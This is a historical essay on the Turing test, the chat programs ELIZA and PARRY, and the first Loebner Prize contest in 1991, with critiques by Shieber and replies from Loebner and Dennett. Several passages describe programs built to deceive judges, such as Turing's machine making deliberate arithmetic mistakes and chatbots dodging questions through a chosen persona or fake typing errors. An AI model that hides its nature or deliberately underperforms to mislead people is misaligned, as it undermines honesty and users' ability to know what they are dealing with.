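# Scarce dialogue data, the Loebner Prize and Turing tests of chatbots

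## Turing's test and the first chat programs, 1950 to 1990

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, usually by typed text. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, but for about fifty years most of them sounded unnatural. They repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation, or replied to something nobody had said. One common explanation was that too little recorded conversation existed for programs to learn from. This was hard to check during the shortage, but two developments have made it easier. Companies now train language models (programs that learn from text how to produce more of it) on billions of words, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that judges in short text chats did no better than chance at telling a suitably prompted model from a person.

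The diagnosis includes two claims, that programs lacked conversation to learn from and that this lack made them sound wrong. Neither claim is much use without a way to measure how natural a program sounds. For most of this history, the measure was the extent to which a judge took the program for a person. The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, was the longest-running attempt to measure chatbots this way, but the idea is older than the first chat programs.

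### Turing's imitation game

The English mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman by teleprinter, without seeing them and knowing them only as X and Y, and must decide which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and may answer a question about the length of his hair by describing a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though this helps little because the man can also claim to be the woman. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

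Turing's criterion compares two error rates. If judges pick the wrong player in 30 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine meets the criterion when they also pick wrongly in about 30 of every 100 games it plays. Turing does not set a fixed error rate that a machine must reach.

The 30% figure usually attached to Turing comes from a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. The prediction is fairly modest, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and Turing still expected judges to be right a good deal more often than wrong. He presented it as a conjecture, and the paper does not make 30% a pass mark.

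Turing described his test loosely enough that readers disagree about what it is. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, found two games in his paper. In the first, the judge tries only to pick out the woman and may never learn that a machine is involved. In the second, a man plays against the machine, and the judge must say which is which. People now call the second game the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a person from a program. Contest organisers call the hidden person the confederate. The second game lacks the baseline error rate that games between a man and a woman supplied in the first.

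Turing wanted the judge to be free to ask about almost anything. Researchers now call this open-domain conversation, meaning talk that can turn to any subject and has no task to complete. In his sample questions, a player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would expose it. He assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would, which includes sometimes being slow, ignorant or wrong.

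Turing thought the problem of producing the machine's answers was "mainly one of programming". He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a simple program modelled on a child's mind and then educating it.

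Turing had tried teaching one small machine by reward and punishment, without much success. He noted that a pupil who gets nothing else from the teacher receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs a richer channel, such as a language. One of his suggestions was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He never suggested giving the machine a stock of recorded conversation. The closest he came was a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet when a switch trips, which he mentioned only as an "easy contrivance" that nobody should mistake for thought.

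### One hidden partner or two

Turing also describes a smaller version of his game, without player B. He points out that examiners already play it in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has merely learned it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then brings up Christmas and Mr Pickwick. Such an examination is very hard to prepare for because each question grows out of the last answer.

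Researchers now call this smaller version a two-party test, in which the judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a program at once and picks the human. In both, the pass rate is the share of verdicts in which the judge takes the program for the human, but the two rates do not mean the same thing.

In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a program and must choose which one is human. If the program talks exactly like a person and the organisers assign the positions at random, the judge will choose the program half the time, however suspicious or trusting he is, so the chance level is 50%. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, and the same program would pass as often as real people do. A 60% pass rate would match real people if wary judges accepted only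 60% of them, but it would be poor if trusting judges accepted 90%. A judge who says "human" to everybody gives every program a pass rate of 100%. A two-party pass rate therefore needs to be compared with the human confederates' own pass rate, and 50% has no special meaning.

Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party test should be harder for a program because the judge can compare it directly with a person, rather than with an idea of how people talk, and knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine. They add that a program that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a person, while one that scores 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a person. The second conclusion applies only to the judges and conversation length tested. A pass rate far above 50% would mean that judges can tell the program and the person apart but misidentify which is which.

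### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes as the first program designed explicitly for conversation with people. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a lady. The user typed on a typewriter connected to a large computer, and the computer typed back. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the program in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, with the stated aim of dispelling its magic.

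ELIZA is a general engine for rearranging sentences, and a separate script determines its replies. The famous script, DOCTOR, makes it reply roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, by turning the patient's remarks back into questions. The engine reads the user's sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords and swapping the pronouns, so that "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". The highest-ranked keyword in the sentence determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply is a question about whom in particular the user has in mind, rather than just the sentence repeated back.

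Each keyword has a list of patterns, and the engine tries them in order until one matches. A pattern is a sequence of fixed words with gaps that match any number of other words. A match splits the user's sentence into numbered pieces, and a reply template inserts one of them into a stock phrase. Each time the same pattern matches, the engine uses the next template, so the wording does not repeat until the list runs out.

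In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types, "He says I'm depressed much of the time." The only keyword is "I'm", which the engine has already changed to "you're". The rule for that keyword drops the words before it, expands the rest to "you are depressed much of the time", and passes it to the rules for "I". One pattern there matches "you are" followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", with any words or none between and after. The first template for that pattern inserts the matched word to produce "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The user replies that it's true and that she is unhappy. This fits the same pattern, and the engine uses the second template to ask whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy.

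The engine discarded "He says", so it treated the boyfriend's opinion as a fact about the patient. The reply still reads like sympathy, and the exchange makes sense because the patient then confirms that opinion.

A small change to the input breaks it. If the user types "I am not sad", the swap turns this into "you are not sad". The same pattern still fits, because the gap between "are" and "sad" accepts any words, including "not", so the first template produces "I am sorry to hear you are sad". A programmer could add a pattern for "not", but would then need more for "hardly", "no longer" and "I was never one of those people who are sad".

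If a sentence contains no keyword, the engine either returns to an earlier remark or prints a stock line. It can return to earlier remarks because, whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, it also stores a rephrased copy of that sentence. Near the end of the sample conversation, when the user types "Bullies", the engine retrieves one of these copies and asks whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This looks like the cleverest reply in the conversation, but the program produced it because it found no keyword in "Bullies". When the engine doesn't use a stored remark, it prints one of four stock lines, such as "Please go on". Later researchers call such a line a generic reply, meaning one that fits almost any remark and conveys no information.

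The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. He wrote the keywords, patterns and templates by hand, and the program did not learn from examples of conversation. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) also note in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that neither ELIZA nor its best-known successor, PARRY, learned from data. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version would converse with many people and learn something from each of them. But he saw an obstacle in that ELIZA was designed to hide its failures to understand, while a program that learns from conversation has to reveal them so that the other person can correct them.

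Weizenbaum credited the setting for how well such a simple program worked. A psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the doctor has never heard of boats. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks, so the script needed no store of facts.

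Some of the people who used ELIZA were, in his words, "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what experimental design would make it rigorous. He had not run one: he gives no count of the people fooled, and there was no confederate for comparison. Other users knew quite well that they were typing to a computer and, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, still wanted privacy to confide in it. People's tendency to credit a simple program with understanding has since acquired the name ELIZA effect. It overlaps with the Turing test only in part, since a person can feel understood by something she would never mistake for a human, and only the mistake counts as a pass. (Faced with a real person as rival, ELIZA still got 23% of the verdicts when Jones and Bergen used it to check that their judges were paying attention.)

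Weizenbaum himself did not think that keeping up a conversation showed much understanding. He wrote that the crucial test is whether somebody can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) took a milder view, writing that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely.

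### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford University's computer science department, created PARRY to model a mental illness. The program, first described in 1971, simulates a paranoid patient, and the interviewer may type anything, one sentence at a time. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, explain how it works. The program checks each sentence for word patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" counts as mental harm and raises a number labelled anger, while a threat such as electric shock raises one labelled fear. A third number, mistrust, depends on the other two. All three fall again when the interviewer types something kind or neutral.

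The program then picks a prewritten sentence from one of several lists, depending on the type of input, the topic and the three numbers. For example, mental harm and high anger together lead to the hostile list, which has lines like "Do you know what you are doing?" If the program recognises nothing, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the current topic or brings up a new one. A "strong" version has delusions about the Mafia, and a "weak" one is only suspicious. In one printed interview, the patient gives his name as Harold Smith, says he went to the races at Bay Meadows, and complains of crooked gambling and of gangsters with too much power. PARRY relied heavily on this kind of invented character, called a persona, which has a background and a manner.

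Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had eight psychiatrists each interview two patients by teletype, PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia. They did not tell the psychiatrists that a program was involved. A member of the team corrected the psychiatrists' misspellings before the text reached PARRY, but not before it reached the human patients. The eight interviewers and 33 other psychiatrists who read the transcripts rated how paranoid each patient seemed. Eleven judges rated the strong version of PARRY more paranoid than the human patient, and two rated it less paranoid. Four rated the weak version more paranoid than the human patient, and eighteen rated it less paranoid. The ratings thus differed in the direction Colby's settings predicted, which is some evidence that the model captured something about paranoia.

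In the better-known experiment, Colby and Hilf mailed 100 psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, and asked them directly which was the program. They then did the same with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, in case the psychiatrists were simply unfamiliar with computers. Each judge chose between two transcripts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, as in a three-party test. A further mailing in the 1973 paper used a control program, RANDOM-PARRY, which printed PARRY's sentences at random whatever the interviewer had typed.

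| Judges | Program | Replies | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 | 35 |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 69 | 34 | 35 |

The results in the first two rows appear to beat Turing's forecast by more than a quarter of a century, since judges were right only about half the time. But the samples are small. With 41 replies, the true share of psychiatrists who could tell the difference might be anywhere from about 36% to about 67%. A more serious weakness is that the judges could only read the interviews, not ask questions. The psychiatrists who did ask the questions didn't know that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf withheld this on purpose, to avoid irrelevant questions, and said that the 1971 model would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves.

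The most damaging result is in the third row, where RANDOM-PARRY, which ignores what the interviewer types, did as well as PARRY. A score at chance level therefore cannot be evidence that PARRY followed the conversation. Differences appeared when the researchers asked for ratings on separate scales. Psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY about twice as bizarre as the human patients, with PARRY in between. On failure to understand language, PARRY scored clearly worse than the patients and not significantly better than RANDOM-PARRY. Colby and Hilf concluded that the question "which is the machine?" is too coarse to give a programmer useful information, and recommended the separate ratings instead.

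The interviewers' recorded comments help explain the result. One psychiatrist asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, and PARRY replied by asking what information he had on the underworld. He described this as "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and called it common in paranoia. When a later answer did not follow from the question, he noticed, but treated the error as a symptom, suggesting that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Three clinicians who tried early versions of the program instead diagnosed brain damage, a diagnosis Colby's team attributed to the program's poor grasp of language.

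Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, uses the name "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of choosing a character who is expected to give irrelevant answers. He also quotes a 1974 parody in which Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that responded just as such a patient does, "not at all", and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Weizenbaum's point was that matching a human who says little, or makes little sense, is no achievement. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022), in *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, treat PARRY as an edge case for a similar reason, because it was compared with paranoid patients.

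The parody is a little unfair to Colby, because his strong and weak versions shifted the ratings as he had predicted, and a typewriter could not have done that. But it seems right as a criticism of the headline result. It also applies to every later contest, because the result depends as much on the choice of human as on the choice of program. Colby's team had noticed this in informal trials. When a human partner joked around or ignored the usual rules of conversation, ordinary judges could not tell him from a program with a limited grasp of language.

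### Two kinds of shortage

ELIZA and PARRY had too few things to say, a problem much older than computers. Colby and his colleagues quote René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that one could imagine a machine that utters words when touched, but never one that arranges its speech to reply appropriately to everything said in its presence. Descartes's machine lacks what is now called coverage, the share of what people say for which a program has a fitting reply, stored or learned. People cannot write enough replies by hand to cover open conversation. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a quadrillion five-word strings. If only one string in a million made sense, a billion remarks would remain, and Turing's billion binary digits of storage would provide only one digit for each.

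A corpus is a stored collection of text or recorded conversation used to build or train a program. Learning from these examples is appealing because the program may then answer remarks that no programmer foresaw, but it needs a lot of data. Serban and colleagues estimated that the neural networks of the 2010s, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical settings, needed hundreds of millions or even billions of words. One meaning of "too little data" is therefore that there are too few examples to cover what people say.

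Dialogue data can also be scarce because the available examples are of the wrong kind. Serban and colleagues sort corpora by whether people spoke or typed, whether they talked to each other or to a machine, whether the setting was natural or constrained, and whether the talk came from life or from fiction. They note that in the 1990s industry gave researchers fairly large collections for certain tasks, such as recordings from technical support lines. A program trained on those recordings would have had plenty of conversation to learn from, but little that would help it answer a judge's question about its weekend. Film dialogue covers everyday topics like this, but real people don't talk the way film characters do. More recordings of the same sort would add data without supplying the missing kind of conversation.

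Weizenbaum's ELIZA engine could not learn, so a library of recorded therapy sessions would have changed its replies only if a programmer had read them and written new rules. Neither kind of shortage therefore explains ELIZA's apology to somebody who is not sad. A lack of recorded conversation could hold back only programs able to use such data, and in open-ended chat these first appeared in the 1990s, when there were only a few.

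## The first Loebner contest, 1991

Colby's psychiatrists interviewed PARRY in a research study, and most of his judges only read transcripts. The Loebner Prize made the test a public event, with members of the public asking the questions. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, made theatre equipment in New York. *In Response* (Loebner, 1994) describes how he planned a conversational program in the early 1980s and realised that, even if it worked, he would have nowhere to prove that it could pass Turing's test. He never wrote the program, but he kept the idea of a contest.

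Robert Epstein, a psychologist who directed the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, organised the first contest. In *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), he says that Loebner told him the idea in 1985 and later pledged $100,000 in prize money. A committee began meeting in January 1990 and spent nearly two years on the rules. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen chaired it for the first year, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then took over. Weizenbaum was also a member. Loebner required only that the contest take place every year and that somebody win a prize each time. The first prize was $1,500. The $100,000 was for the first program to pass an unrestricted test, after which the contest would end.

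### Rules that protected the programs

The committee did not believe that any program of the time could handle open-domain conversation. "There is simply too much to know, and computers know very little," Epstein writes. The committee therefore held a restricted test, which limited both the topic and the kind of question the judges could ask.

Each terminal had a sign with a single topic, and the judge had to stick to it. The programmers chose the topics for their own programs. The committee wanted ordinary subjects, since a program that knew all about moon rocks would be too easy to recognise. Judges also had to avoid "trickery or guile" and talk as they would to another person. The committee recruited them through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computing.

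Peter Seibel, who bought printouts of all 80 conversations and interviewed one of the judges, Rose-Ann San Martino, describes how the judges were selected in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992). Forty people answered the advertisement. At the interviews they typed to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything, and the interviewers then asked whether they had been talking to a person or a computer. More than half said a person. The organisers drew their ten judges from this group, so even a program no better than ELIZA was likely to get some favourable verdicts.

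Turing's arrangement of one program beside one person did not suit a contest with several entrants. Each program would have needed an equally matched human rival, which the committee saw no way to guarantee. Programs that had competed only against their own rivals would also have been hard to rank. The committee instead planned for ten terminals, six for programs and four for human confederates, and each judge would talk to all of them in turn.

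Each judge then ranked the terminals from least to most human. According to Epstein, the program with the best median rank won, while Shieber says the highest average rank won. The committee agreed that, to pass, a program needed a median rank equal to or higher than that of a human confederate.

Finally, the judge drew a single line across the list to separate the terminals they thought were people from those they thought were computers. The line had no effect on the prize, but the committee wanted it because a ranking alone does not show whether a judge took a program for a person. The organisers told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were programs, which limited where a sensible judge could draw the line.

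These verdicts resemble those of a two-party test, because each judge talked to one partner at a time and could call several of them human. A program's score should therefore be compared with the confederates' scores.

### Eight terminals instead of ten

The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, before an audience of about 200 who followed the conversations on large screens. At the start, none of the three IBM computers rented for the confederates would communicate with the judges' room. After almost two hours, the committee went ahead with only two confederates, leaving eight terminals.

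Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee in the confederates' room, says the committee also shortened each conversation from about 15 minutes to about 7 to suit the press's deadlines. But Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and Seibel puts each conversation at 14. The clock times in the published excerpts run from about 1:11 to 2:55. Eight 13-minute turns would fill almost exactly that span, and eight 7-minute turns only about half of it, so the conversations were probably longer than Shieber reports.

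Shieber and Epstein between them give enough detail to reconstruct the verdicts.

| Hidden partner | Topic | Judges who said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Lisette Gozo, confederate | Women's clothing | 10 of 10 |
| Cynthia Clay, confederate | Shakespeare's plays | 7 of 10 |
| Joseph Weintraub's program | Whimsical conversation | 5 of 10 |
| Peter and Kenneth Colby's program | Problems in romantic relationships | 2 of 10 |
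| A simulated seven-year-old | Second-grade school topics | 1 of 10 |
| Three other programs | Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | 0 of 30 |

The judges gave 60 verdicts on programs and mistook the program for a human in eight of them, or about 13%. Five of the eight were for Weintraub's program. The other five programs, one of them by the creator of PARRY, fooled a judge in only three of 50 verdicts.

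Half the judges in 1991 mistook Weintraub's program for a human. Turing had forecast that judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time by about 2000. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, on the committee's behalf, threatened to sue.

This comparison with Turing's test is weak. Turing's judges could ask about anything and were meant to try to catch the machine, whereas these judges had to stay on one topic and avoid trick questions. They accepted the two human confederates in 17 of 20 verdicts, or 85%, well above the program's rate. The program ranked third, behind both confederates, and so failed the committee's own standard for passing. The sample was also very small. If five judges in ten call a program human, the true rate among similar judges could be anywhere from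 about 20% to about 80%. Weintraub's program also got the attention because it had done best out of six, so chance may have raised its score.

The audience's responses are some direct evidence that the setting mattered. Audience members also filled in forms, and Epstein collected 77. They ranked the same three terminals at the top, in the same order as the judges, but only five people labelled Weintraub's program human, and ten left the question blank. People who claimed expertise in computer science ranked the terminals much as the others did, so technical knowledge does not explain why the audience did so much better than the judges. Epstein suggests that being able to talk to each other helped the audience. They could also watch several judges question the same terminal, so a line that sounded witty once might sound canned the second time.

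### How two missing confederates biased the line

Losing two confederates created a more technical problem. Judges had to put at least two terminals on the human side of the line. With the four confederates originally planned, a judge who mistook one person for a machine could still have filled the human side with the other three. With only two, any judge who followed the instructions and mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a program for a person. The reverse did not hold, because a judge could put both people and a program on the human side.

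Shieber thought that this might account for one or two of the eight errors. Epstein replied, in a 1992 letter to a fellow committee member, that two judges had ignored the instructions and put only one terminal on the human side. He added that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one confederate. By his count, the instructions could have forced a judge to mistake a program for a person in only two cases. Shieber answered that this was his point. Both counts leave at least six errors that the line cannot explain.

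### "Whimsical conversation"

Weintraub was a computer consultant who ran a small software company in Queens, and his entry was a modified version of a program he sold as PC Therapist. Discover (1992) reports that he started on it in 1986, after finding ELIZA repetitive and boring. According to Seibel, the program contained thousands of quotations, such as "A liar should have a good memory". It also swapped pronouns and turned sentences back into questions, as ELIZA did. Discover adds that it analysed the grammar of each sentence and stored things people said to it that could reappear in later replies.

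The transcripts show the two main techniques working together. One judge remarked that it had been a long day, said it was time for some fun, complained about the weather and asked for a joke that might lift the clouds. In Shieber's version of the exchange, the program began, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then asked why the judge needed to tell it about being ready for fun, and ended with a long groan. According to Shieber, "weather" or "clouds" triggered the first sentence, while the second was the judge's own remark with the pronouns changed. The program had not understood the request for a joke, but the stored line happened to be one, so it looked like an answer.

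The program made mistakes when its swapping rules did not fit a sentence. A few minutes later, the same judge accused it of making things difficult and added "aren't you?" The program turned the complaint into a reply ending in "aren't i?" Another judge, tired of evasions, asked whether it couldn't "once just answer" plainly when the question was plain. The program replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?" When a third judge remarked on the whimsy of poets, the program repeated the remark word for word after "How do you know". The judge asked whether it was repeating things for laughs, and it apologised for sometimes repeating itself and blamed a lost electronic organiser. The word "repeating" probably triggered a stored apology, but the reply made the fault look like a personal quirk.

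Weintraub's program also imitated typing, showing characters on the judge's screen one at a time and going back to correct wrong letters. The committee had argued for months over whether to allow this. Weizenbaum considered it trivial and irrelevant, but the committee left it to the programmers. Several tried it, with mixed results, and one program corrected its mistakes ten times faster than any person could type. Epstein thinks Weintraub won partly because his imitation was better. Epstein also found that word length, sentence length and standard measures of reading difficulty did not predict how human the judges thought a terminal was.

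The topic, whimsical conversation, probably helped more than any of this. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation, at least as Weintraub's program practised it, is a style rather than a subject, and consists largely of non sequiturs. A program that claims to know about wine fails visibly when it can't answer a question about wine, but Weintraub's program could say almost anything and stay on topic. Judges could take a nonsensical reply as whimsy and a fitting one as a sign of a person. PARRY had used the same trick by simulating a paranoid patient, and Shieber named it PARRY's finesse. He called it an artful dodge of the rules and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding it.

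The rule against trickery made the finesse very hard to expose. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program, and Weintraub could not think of a permitted way. He first suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber told him that this counted as trickery. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

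One judge typed that playing PacMan had been more intellectually exciting. But San Martino told Seibel that she really felt the program had a personality, and that she felt "a sort of sadness" when she learned it was not a person.

The other programs' failures couldn't be excused in this way. When a judge asked the dry martini program what gin is made of and what food goes with a martini, it replied that it wasn't sure, didn't know and couldn't say. The simulated seven-year-old, Lori, answered most questions about school with "I don't know". When San Martino asked about maths, it told her that "Acts are the way we make changes", and it repeated this when she asked about learning to read. These are generic replies, or stored lines that came up in the wrong place. Even within a single topic, judges could ask more questions than the programmers could cover. Weintraub won without solving this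 problem, by finding a topic on which a reply didn't have to fit the question.

Doug Lenat, who was leading a ten-year project to give a computer common sense, thought that such programs lacked knowledge about the world rather than recorded conversation. He told Discover that he planned to enter 10 million everyday facts by 1994, and that his program would then be able to learn from books and hold conversations. He dismissed the contest, saying that restricting the questions makes it harder to tell whether something is intelligent.

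### The Shakespeare expert

The judges also made mistakes about people. Cynthia Clay, a writer and Shakespeare enthusiast, had answered the same advertisement, and the interviewers made her a confederate because she knew so much about the plays. She often quoted long passages word for word, and at least one judge decided that she was a computer because no human being "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Her replies also reached the screen in complete blocks, which probably counted against her. The committee had wanted at least one confederate to send messages this way because some of the programs did.

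Accounts differ on how many judges made this mistake. Epstein gives two in a 1992 letter but three in his chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test*. Seibel also gives two, while Shieber and *Discover* give three. A count of two instead of three would raise the confederates' acceptance rate only from 85% to 90%.

Turing had foreseen something like this when he had his imagined machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In Boston, a person seemed like a machine because they knew too much, while a program seemed more human because it typed badly. Some of the judges were evidently comparing their partners with their idea of how computers behave, which in 1991 included complete knowledge and text without typing errors. A judge with a different idea of computers might have reached the opposite verdict on the same conversation.

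### Shieber's critique

Shieber's main complaint was that the contest had no clear purpose, and he did not think better equipment or a fairer line would have saved it. The official aim was to advance "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", but he could not see how a contest like this would do so. He thought it had brought publicity for artificial intelligence without improving anyone's understanding of it. Turing's test did have a purpose, because a machine that could not be told from a person in unrestricted conversation would have shown intelligent behaviour. Once the committee limited the conversation, passing no longer showed that.

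Shieber also thought that the limits failed at their own purpose, because limiting a program's topic is different from limiting its task. A program that lets people withdraw money from a bank account by typing a request has a much easier task than one that chats about finance, because it needs to handle only a narrow set of requests. He compared limiting the topic alone to asking the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage to build a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier to build than an unrestricted one.

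The referees had already struggled to decide what the rules meant. Judges were supposed to ask only what they might ask a stranger in the next seat on a plane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a question about zoos was fine, but asking whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket was a trick. Asking whether the city has many marmosets sounded odd. Asking whether its zoo has many seemed acceptable, though one referee thought this was no longer about Washington. During the contest, somebody asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". She replied, "His brooding", and went back to Shakespeare, while the referees behind her worried about whether she had left the subject.

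Shieber compared the Loebner Prize with the Kremer Prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and in 1977 a team under Paul MacCready won the prize with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber credits the prize's success to its definite aim of drawing people into a field where nobody was active, and to a target just beyond what engineers could already do. The necessary science of aerodynamics, materials and the human body already existed, but somebody had to put it together.

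Shieber then imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, the time of Leonardo da Vinci, with a competition every year and a guaranteed winner. A clever man with springs on his shoes wins the first one. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so all the competitors build bigger springs, and twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. This last detail was aimed at Epstein, who had said after the Boston contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA. Shieber answered that the contest could not detect the progress researchers had made. They had learned a good deal about language, but none of it was yet useful to somebody who had to amuse a judge for a few minutes. By then they also understood how hard the problem was, so few of them entered. According to Discover, the organisers boasted of more than 130 requests for application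 forms, but Epstein admitted that they received not many more entries than the six they accepted.

I think this is the strongest part of the critique, and the second contest, in December 1992, supported it. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed" after Weintraub won again with the same strategy under a new topic, "men vs. women". The number of programs had fallen from six to three.

Shieber did not want to replace the contest with an easier test, because he thought any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks. He had seen this happen in a series of annual language-processing tests sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The tasks were narrow and the scoring was objective, and over several years the entrants moved towards simple tricks that scored well, such as spotting keywords and filling in templates. He proposed instead a prize modelled on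 the Nobel, which a committee would award only occasionally, for a particular discovery that contributed to Turing's goal, even if it gave no advantage in a current Turing test. Specialists would check the work, and thinkers from other fields would keep the committee from simply following fashion. Such a prize would probably have rewarded better work, but it would not have measured how humanlike the programs were, which the Loebner contest at least attempted to do.

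### The replies

Dennett defended the prize by telling Shieber that he expected to learn little about artificial intelligence from it for a long time, but perhaps something worthwhile about social psychology. Shieber objected that nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment. He was right, so nobody can say how much of Clay's result was due to her learning and how much to her typing. Still, the best findings from Boston are about the judges, as Dennett had hoped. Epstein also thought the contest had shown at least as much about people's failings as judges as about the failings of computers.

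The restrictions were awkward for Dennett, who had warned in 1985 that limiting the judges' questions often leads to "drastic overestimation of the powers of actually existing computer systems". The headlines after the contest bore him out. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test*, he calls the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test but credits the contests with bringing unexpected observations to light. Epstein defends the restrictions as temporary protection for programs that would otherwise have lost at once. The committee had talked of holding an unrestricted test every fifth year or so, and most members expected people to beat the programs easily, perhaps for decades.

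Loebner's reply, *In Response*, is more combative. He gives three reasons for the prize. The first was to develop the Turing test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without anyone holding one. Shieber had mocked him for saying that nobody was doing anything about artificial intelligence. Loebner says that *Computerworld* misquoted him and that he had been talking about the Turing test. His claim that 1991 was the first formal trial overlooks Colby's experiments with PARRY, although Colby's informed judges could only read transcripts.

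His second reason was to advance artificial intelligence. He hoped machines would eventually do all the work and leave everyone unemployed, which he considered a good thing. His third was to run a social experiment. Loebner had trained as a sociologist and suspected that the field was at a point where one person's small push could set it in motion.

He gives two answers to the point about springs. The first is that an annual prize gives people time for long-term work, because there will always be another contest to enter when they finish. The second is that research on springs might have been useful for its own sake. He cites a letter in which Mozart complained that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and argues that if people had tried hard to fly with springs, they might have understood elasticity sooner and Mozart would have had a more comfortable journey.

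The second answer is fair in principle, since research often proves useful somewhere unexpected, but Loebner doesn't name any such contribution from chat programs. The first answer misses the objection. Shieber worried that while some people spent ten years studying wings, the contest would pay and publicise the people with springs, and that each year's result would be taken as a measure of the whole field. Nobody doubted that those studying wings could enter in the eleventh year.

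Loebner came to roughly agree with Shieber about the topic limit. In a 2003 letter to Salon, written after the organisers had dropped the limit, he called it a "horrible rule" and asked how the contest now differed from the one Turing had described.

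## How contest programs found something to say, 1992 to 2019

Weintraub also won three of the next four contests. Almost any reply suited his whimsical style, so he did not have to cover a subject. In 1995 the organisers stopped limiting the judges to a topic. To answer sensibly, a program now needed replies to anything a judge might type.

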